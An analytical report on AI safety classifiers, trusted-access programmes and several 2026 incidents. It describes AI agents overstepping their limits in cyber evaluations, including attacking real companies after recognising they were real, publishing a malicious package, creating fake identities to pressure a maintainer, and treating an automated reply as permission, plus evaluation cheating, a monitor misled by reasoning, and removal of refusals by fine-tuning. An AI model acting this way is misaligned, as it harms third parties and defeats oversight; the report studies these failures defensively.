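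| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | 30 days by default for Mythos |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Cyber refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra | Customer's existing settings |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Cyber refusals on Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, plus access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Customer's existing settings |

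OpenAI vets users more strictly for more capable models. A Blue member can use Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, only with the standard safeguards, although OpenAI is working to change this. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red. Even with that approval, the system can block, slow or reroute a request, and the model can refuse it.

Even with approval, a software customer gets the reduced safeguards only after enabling Daybreak for a particular project and selecting it in each request. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, omits the setting, the standard safeguards apply. This default is sensible because it limits the reduced safeguards to work that somebody has deliberately marked as security work, and because a mistake in the setup causes an unnecessary refusal instead of an unguarded answer.

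OpenAI has a smaller counterpart for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Through it, the company offers a less restricted service to institutions with service agreements, which it selects after considering their governance, biosafety and security.

### What the developer can still see

Records of how a model is used become more important once its developer has relaxed the blocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began to require 30 days of data retention for all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It wanted the records partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

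Thirty days is short compared with a weapons project that takes months. A reviewer who became suspicious in the fifth month would normally find only the latest part of the conversation, unless earlier monitoring had raised an alarm. A cyberattack can unfold in days, so the same period covers much more of it.

Some of the customers with the fewest restrictions are also exempt from having their conversations stored. Eligible security customers who have zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not store their conversations, can keep it for Mythos 5.2 temporarily. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the conversations on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety checks on them there. Until it is ready, Anthropic has given up part of both the blocking and the records for these customers, so it relies more on the original vetting.

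Joining Daybreak does not change a customer's retention settings, so OpenAI can face the same problem. For the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to first set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

### How people lose access

Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on for an exempt customer if it sees signs of misuse. Individual exemptions should make this easier, because ending one employee's exemption is a much smaller step than ending a pharmaceutical company's, so Anthropic can act on weaker evidence.

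OpenAI also withdraws access for reasons other than suspected misuse. An individual who turns off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, can lose Daybreak approval and must then verify their identity again. Fixing the security problem does not guarantee that OpenAI will restore access. This policy cuts off accounts that have become easier to steal before anyone steals them, but it causes honest users some inconvenience.

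Governments can withdraw access too. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. During the suspension, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to a security tool.

Like the bans discussed earlier, these measures do little about a finished exploit or protocol saved on the user's own computer.

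There is little public evidence so far of abuse through these programmes. Anthropic reports that the misuse cases in its September threat report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly reassuring about Mythos, but few organisations had access to it during that period, and skilled attackers with a trusted account would be among the hardest to catch.

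### Small laboratories and foreign researchers

These programmes give AI companies a say in who can do advanced work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that gets the strongest model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so the developer's decision about access may help determine which firms win customers.

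Small organisations are at a disadvantage even if nobody means to exclude them. SecurityWeek reports that Glasswing has focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. A large company has security and legal departments to handle the requirements and paperwork, but a five-person university laboratory may have neither. Without a service agreement, the laboratory also doesn't qualify for OpenAI's biology programme. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only in September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, but Anthropic now invites researchers to apply.

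Researchers abroad face further obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and export controls can exclude a foreign laboratory even if it would pass vetting. Wybitul notes that a biologist may also work in a country that doesn't issue the certificate a developer accepts.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI uses objective criteria and strong identity checks and aims to serve legitimate users "of all sizes". Daybreak Blue partly meets that aim, because an individual with a paid plan and a security key can apply without an employer's backing. Anthropic has extended Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries and offers those outside it a separate security product. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing cases by hand where researchers cannot get the usual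 certificates.

Restricted access may also harm small laboratories less than it seems if they can use a slightly weaker model with reduced safeguards. On one protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. If that small gap is typical, a laboratory allowed to use Opus without the biology safeguards would get most of the benefit of Mythos, though it would still have to pass vetting.

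Some of the inequality in access serves a safety purpose. Access keys are easier to steal from a laboratory with poor security, whatever its researchers intend, and a developer has less information for vetting an institution it doesn't know. These problems justify stricter checks or narrower access more easily than they justify giving such institutions no way to apply.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, so a rejected applicant may not find out why they failed. Secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but it also leaves an honest researcher who fails them with no way to show that the decision was wrong.

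## What happened when models were tested with cyber classifiers off?

Testers also run models with the classifiers off. If a model fails to break into a practice network because a classifier cut off its answers, the tester learns that the classifier works but not whether the model could have broken in. A developer needs to know what the unguarded model can do before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Testing without classifiers also indicates what an attacker could achieve with a good jailbreak or stolen weights.

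AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much a classifier could hide, because all three OpenAI models tested might have scored zero with classifiers on. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards and told them to take control of the network's research section. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

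The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was there to respond, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who would also have to get past the classifiers.

### Misuse by people and overreach by models

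Developers built cyber classifiers mainly to stop people from using a model for attacks. Switching them off for a test adds little risk of this kind if the testers are trustworthy and keep their access secure. The incidents of 2026 involved a different risk, because a model working on a task it had legitimately been given attacked systems that were not part of the task. AISI's *Incident Report* makes the same distinction between people who misuse public models and capable agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps on their own) that exceed their authority in internal or privileged settings.

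A classifier could reduce both risks, because malicious code looks much the same whether a person asked for it or an agent wrote it on its own initiative. But a classifier that only detects dangerous content can't distinguish an attack on a practice network from one on a real company. Preventing overreach therefore depends more on isolating the test, giving clear instructions and monitoring the agent.

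### Claude breaks into real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

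Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, provided the environments. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without Anthropic's usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but still had their safety training.

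Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. In September, it reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
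| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the environment as simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

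Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The attacks on them used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so they show little about the limits of the models' abilities.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. The models had been told they were offline, so it seemed fairly reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards this conclusion and that their behaviour had been reckless.

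Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop also seems less reassuring than it did at first, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

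Correcting the false statement in the prompt would have fixed only part of the problem. A model that tends to explain away warnings also needs a barrier outside the model, such as a classifier or a network it cannot leave.

### AISI's runs with open internet access

AISI had its own incident between July 25 and 28. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs.

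Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

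Sol's actions were more limited. It reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). The server did not work as intended. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it said that several had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

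The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had some warning, because a week before the incident it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It now says it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

Still, the setup doesn't explain everything, because the models behaved so differently. If the other five models had overreached as often as Mythos 5, AISI would almost certainly have seen it in 44 runs. But they may have been no safer than Sol, because at Sol's rate of one run in 35, AISI would have had about a 28% chance of seeing no overreach. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, which is only roughly true because some agents reused what others had left behind.

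The task also contributed to the overreach. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made it look as if the task had no solution within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes overreached even when it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

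Later experiments support the view that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the GitHub attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Unambiguous evidence had stopped the same model in Anthropic's malicious package experiment, so it is hard to predict when a warning will work.

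### GPT-6 Astra attacks simulated targets

AISI next tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour in a simulated security test, with the cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software that the target uses. The model completed one on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

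AISI then made the limits clearer by telling the model that it could attack only the local systems named in its instructions. Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so they would be harder to control than Astra in a setting where a person reads such requests.

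OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is more favourable, reporting that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both results could be right, because AISI gave the models a security test with opportunities to attack, while OpenAI's tests resembled ordinary work. Astra may therefore be safer than Sol for most customers but riskier for a security team.

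The main limitation of AISI's test is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would.

### Would classifiers have prevented the breaches?

In July, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified" in its three incidents. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) had asked the company for its logs but did not get them. In a letter of September 2, he wrote that without the logs, the claim was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate." He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

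Anthropic's September assessment gave the claim more support. The company had tested its safeguards against the three incidents and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifiers in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked two. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff.

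This partly answers Casar. Outsiders can now study one incident in detail, and in principle they could check whether Fable 5's classifiers fire on the same steps. They can't do the same for the other incidents without the transcripts.

I find the narrow claim plausible because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a classifier many chances to fire. If it had an independent 5% chance of catching each of 100 harmful steps, it would miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a disguise that works once may work again, but a long attack is still harder to hide than a single question.

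The claim is less reassuring about overreach in general. Anthropic's classifiers block the writing of offensive exploits, which is a large part of a capture-the-flag exercise. They would probably have stopped even the authorised attack on the fictional company, so the model would never have reached the real one. That would have prevented the harm, but it would be little evidence that a classifier can stop an agent that strays from its task while letting a security professional work. Defenders with trusted access need a classifier that does both, but their cyber safeguards are reduced or absent.

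The production safeguards Anthropic tested were Fable 5's classifiers, which it launched in June. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, before that launch. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and the released version of that model had no blocking safeguards against cyberattacks.

Three incidents are also a small sample. A classifier that stops only half of such attacks would stop all three one time in eight. A test on past incidents also doesn't show what an agent would do after being blocked. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get a phone number to register an email account, then found an email provider that didn't require one. An agent this persistent might look for a way around a classifier too.

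The evidence lacks matched runs, in which testers give the same model the same tasks with the classifiers on and off. The figures of 83% and 29.2% come from comparisons between models, so they can't measure how much a classifier helps. A matched test should count completed assignments as well as out-of-scope attacks, because a classifier that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

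Such a test would be impractical at the rate of one breach in 23,500 runs, but it would need far fewer runs in a simulation that provokes the behaviour. If a model attacks in 29% of runs without classifiers, about 50 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall to 5%. Anthropic already has a suitable simulation of one incident. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

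### What Anthropic now asks of external testers

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

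| Practice | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened, isolated environment (a sandbox), by default without internet access, and verify this before every evaluation | The model reaches real systems through a connection that nobody knew was open, as in Anthropic's four incidents |
| Keep the keys for using the model outside the sandbox | The model finds a key and uses it for something else |
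| Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision | The model discovers a flaw during an unsupervised run, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face |
| Check that the challenge can be solved | The model gets stuck and looks for a solution outside the exercise, as in some of AISI's runs |
| State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt | The model treats anything it can reach as a target, as Opus 4.7 did |
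| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope | People discover an attack only after it has happened |

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and gives the model a reason to conclude that any website it reaches must be part of the simulation.

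Astra's behaviour under the clearer prompt shows that instructions alone are not enough. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to review models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that also checks actions and network traffic should be harder to mislead in this way.

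For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This seems to suit testing better than the ordinary cyber classifier, because it leaves the model free to attack the practice network. Testers can then measure what the model can do, while people outside the test still have automatic protection.

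These practices mostly address overreach by models. They would do less to stop a tester's employee from misusing an unguarded model. Preventing that still depends on vetting and secure access. The practices also cover only evaluations so far. Partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work also run it without cyber safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still developing similar practices for them.

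An isolated model can't download tools from the internet, so it may look weaker than it is. AISI accepted this limitation in the Zero Energy test and kept the internet off in every run, but both Astra models still succeeded. The configuration error in that test again gave models unintended access, but this time only to other parts of the simulation.

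## What happened when classifiers were off by mistake?

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic thought the classifiers were running, whereas in its cyber tests it knew they were off but was wrong about the internet connection. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so collecting them is a routine part of making a model.

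The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers, to April 2026. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the company discovered the problem only after publishing its previous Risk Report in February.

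### One flag switched off two protections

Requests from the platforms carried a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Its staff presumably need such a setting, for example to see how a model behaves without classifiers. On contractor traffic, the setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so none of those exchanges reached a reviewer. Anyone who wanted to find them later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

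The safeguards plan Anthropic published in May 2025 combined real-time blocking with offline monitoring. Two layers help most when they fail independently. If each fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. But if a single setting can remove both the block and the record that reviewers would need, applying it to the wrong traffic removes both layers.

The failure was also easy to miss. Users soon complain when a classifier blocks too much, as they did with Fable 5's, but not when it blocks nothing, and the contractors had no obvious reason to report that Claude had answered their questions.

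### Who had access?

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic wrote, referring to the relative novices the classifiers are meant to stop. In a footnote, it added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have gotten a job with one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people are paid to provoke harmful answers.

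The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could have asked for help with a weapon, unlike someone who only rates a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic accidentally exempted about five times as many people from its biological classifiers as its deliberate exemptions outside government could cover in February 2026. But an attacker could not have planned around the gap, because Anthropic itself did not know about it. People looking for a jailbreak can find one posted online, while a contractor would have had to ask a dangerous question and notice that the answer wasn't blocked. Deliberate exploitation was therefore less likely than the number of people suggests. This is less reassuring about someone who already had a weapons project in mind and happened to work for a vendor, or who took the job hoping for fewer restrictions.

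### The search through the transcripts

To check for misuse of the platforms, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million exchanges. The share of transcripts must be higher, because one transcript can contain several exchanges.

Most of the 1,197 flagged transcripts had an innocent explanation. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

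Anthropic was reassured that most of the conversations were short, but conversation length is an imperfect measure of how much help someone got. If 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, the average person had about 2,660, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. Use was probably very uneven, but many contractors must have talked to the models often enough to get sustained help through short conversations. To test Anthropic's assumption, a reviewer would need to group the transcripts by person and check whether anyone kept returning to the same dangerous subject.

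### How much can a clean result show?

The result depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a harmful transcript. The Next Web and Clubic don't give this rate in their accounts of the review. If the model misses a share m of harmful transcripts, and misses are independent, the chance that it flags none of n harmful transcripts is mⁿ.

| Share of harmful transcripts missed | Chance of flagging none of 1 | Chance of flagging none of 5 | Chance of flagging none of 30 |
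|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 4% |

The search is therefore fairly good evidence that no contractor carried out a long weapons project in plain language. If a project had produced 30 transcripts, even a poor detector would probably have flagged at least one. The search is much weaker evidence that there was no single dangerous conversation, because a poor detector might miss half of these.

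Independence is a generous assumption, because someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions could have escaped notice every time for the same reason. If Sonnet 5 judged only what people wrote, it could also have missed a harmless-looking question that drew out a dangerous answer.

Sonnet 5 may have applied a strict standard for "high risk". Cunningham and colleagues' newest classifier flagged 0.05% of live traffic. At that rate, it would have flagged about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges, more than 50 times as many as Sonnet 5 found. The contractors may have talked less about biology than ordinary users, and most of the extra flags would probably have been false alarms. But if Sonnet 5 counted only the most blatant cases as "high risk", the search would have missed subtler ones.

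The red-teaming transcripts are also a weak point. Anthropic treated them as innocent because the exercises were deliberate, but it notes in a footnote that a threat actor could gain access through a red-teaming job. The job would give that person a legitimate reason to try to extract dangerous biology from a model. Staff read 30 of these 378 transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading the transcripts would not settle every case either, because a malicious red-teamer and an honest one might write much the same thing.

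Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by mixing conversations it knows to be harmful into the transcripts and counting how many of them Sonnet 5 flags. The red-teaming exercises might already have produced some of these conversations. If records show which contractors had instructions to ask about biological weapons, the share of their transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough detection rate, at least for attacks that resemble red-teaming.

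### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now thinks the risk at the time was low. The higher rating is consistent with the search finding no clear misuse, since the rating concerns how likely a catastrophe was, and a safeguard can be missing for months without anyone taking advantage.

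The February argument depended on how hard it would be to get persistent help through jailbreaks, trusted users' exemptions or stolen weights. A contractor on a platform with no classifiers needed none of these to get help day after day.

Anthropic had considered a failure of this general kind. In a footnote, it said that if its output classifiers ever went down and the model answered harmful queries, it would regard this as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. It was describing downtime, and an outage that affected every customer would probably have been noticed quickly. When Anthropic wrote the footnote, the classifiers had already been off for contractors for about nine months.

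Mowshowitz doubts that a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so outsiders can tell from the new label which way Anthropic's estimate moved, but not how far. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, a separate decision that it attributed to incidents in cyber evaluations.

### Why there may be other gaps

Anthropic's current rating for known weapons is "low but not negligible", according to Clubic. The rating has not returned to very low, even though the company has closed the gap on the feedback platforms. One likely reason is that finding the gap made Anthropic think there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

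This inference is sound, largely because the gap lasted so long. The average number of undiscovered gaps at any time is roughly the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by how long each lasts. If one appears each year on average and Anthropic finds each within a week, there is about a 2% chance that at least one is open on a given day. If each lasts eleven months, the chance is about 60%. A single case can't establish the typical length, but it shows that a gap can last that long.

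Mowshowitz is also troubled by how long such mistakes persist and how many people they affect. If someone told him they had gotten around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them entirely and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

Other episodes in the August Risk Report fit the pattern. Anthropic's filters for keeping certain alignment research transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several model generations. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which old instructions caused an agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring did not cover these agents, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

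Neither episode involved biological classifiers, so they don't show how many gaps remain in those classifiers. They do suggest that Anthropic has had trouble noticing when a safeguard stops working, especially if the same fault hides the evidence.

### Contractors reach Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure involving its contractors. A few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release and which ran without blocking by biological classifiers.

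The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks. Their access ran through the vendor's environment, not the production API.

The 90-minute response was fast, but it made up very little of the exposure. If the route had been open for three weeks, 90 minutes would be about 0.3% of that time. Nearly all the rest passed before Anthropic knew of the problem, which it learned about from an outside tip, not from its searches for leaked keys.

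This incident involved far fewer people than the gap on the feedback platforms, and its review is easier to trust because Anthropic could check logs of a few known users' activity. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons. He would worry much more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model.

The two failures expose different weaknesses. Better screening by vendors might have kept out some of the people who took the key, but it would not have restored the classifiers on the feedback platforms, where contractors could use the model without them and break no rules.

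### Why the February checks missed the platforms

In February, Anthropic described two checks meant to detect missing protection. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. It also periodically inventoried its models across deployment surfaces to assess whether it could still provide the promised safeguards on each.

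Both checks are sensible. The test prompts would catch a software update that broke the classifier on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's. However, the feedback platforms were not among the three environments, and the company now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An inventory of recognised surfaces can't reveal a missing safeguard on a surface nobody has listed.

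The omission is understandable, though not excusable, because Anthropic's recommended safety standard for known weapons refers to harm through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. A platform where contractors help build the product does not clearly count as either, though it would be just as useful to an attacker as an app.

Anthropic's other sources of information were no better placed to find the problem:

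| Source of information | What it can find | Why it was little help here |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Jailbreaks that beat a working classifier | Participants attacked a separate version of the model with the classifier on |
| Searches of criminal markets | Jailbreaks and stolen keys for sale | Contractors already had access and needed neither |
| Review of flagged exchanges | Misuse that the classifiers notice | The flag had switched off the logging |

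Adding the feedback platforms to the list would fix this case, but it might not be enough for the next one. The cause was a setting attached to requests, and the same computers can serve guarded and unguarded requests at the same time. A test prompt sent without the internal flag would have gone through a working classifier, even if a contractor's request did not. An informative test has to take the same route as users' requests and carry the same settings.

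Developers could also check the list against their traffic. Every exchange with a model that is supposed to have a classifier should produce a classifier score, so any large difference between the number of exchanges and the number of scores points to unguarded traffic, even if nobody has thought of the platform as a surface. On the feedback platforms, the difference would have been about 400,000 exchanges a day.

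A sudden absence of flags can also show that a classifier is off. At the 0.05% rate from Cunningham and colleagues' test, 400,000 daily exchanges would produce about 200 flags a day. Even if contractors triggered the classifier only a hundredth as often, the chance of a week without a flag would be about one in a million. An engineer would notice the absence only if they expected a count from every platform and treated a missing count as a fault. Because logging was off and the platforms weren't in the inventory, engineers may not have been able to see that any counts were missing.

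Making accidental exemptions hard to create would be safer still. A flag that disables a classifier could apply only to named people, expire after a few days, and leave logging on. OpenAI's cyber programme follows a similar principle by making the standard safeguards the default. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. Those measures were a response to the cyber incidents, but the contractor traffic also lacked a control on who could weaken a safeguard.

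Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps in their own systems. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards when the Risk Report came out. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that rivals have no such gaps, since Anthropic did not find its own for most of a year and could not have reported it before then.

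## Do unguarded models from other developers change the case?

Even if Anthropic closed every gap in its own systems, an attacker blocked by Claude's classifiers could use another developer's model. If that model is just as capable and has no classifier, Claude's classifiers mainly inconvenience honest users. A classifier's benefit therefore depends partly on which models people can already download.

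### Why nobody can enforce a classifier on downloaded weights

The developer of a hosted model runs the software that acts on a classifier's score. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights runs that software and can leave the classifier out, even if the developer supplied one. Building the classifier into the model as a linear probe doesn't help, because the probe only produces a number, which the user's program can ignore. A licence could require people to run the classifier, but the developer couldn't see whether they did.

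The developer also loses its other controls, because offline monitoring, bans and jailbreak fixes all rely on traffic passing through its systems. It can't recall the model either. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, argues that open-weight models need especially careful safeguards because release is irrevocable and nobody controls access afterwards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that was too broad and took two months to narrow it. A developer that published weights and then found that it had underestimated the danger could not make a similar correction.

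An open-weight model does keep its refusal training when it is released, but users can remove it with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. An attacker may not need to do this, because "uncensored" versions of many open models are already online.

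DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 have public weights, so someone with a copy can avoid any classifiers on those companies' own websites and APIs. Such classifiers would still stop some attackers who can't run a large model themselves, though these attackers might find another company that hosts the model without classifiers. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past open models' refusals to answer questions about biological threats, and had little difficulty.

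Closed models such as Google's Gemini are different, because the developer controls every authorised copy and can put a classifier in front of each.

### Testing the worst version before release

If users can remove a model's safeguards, the developer should test the model without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI went further and trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

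For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

The biology training helped a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. Even so, the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. The cyber training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly. Without hints,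 neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated networks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

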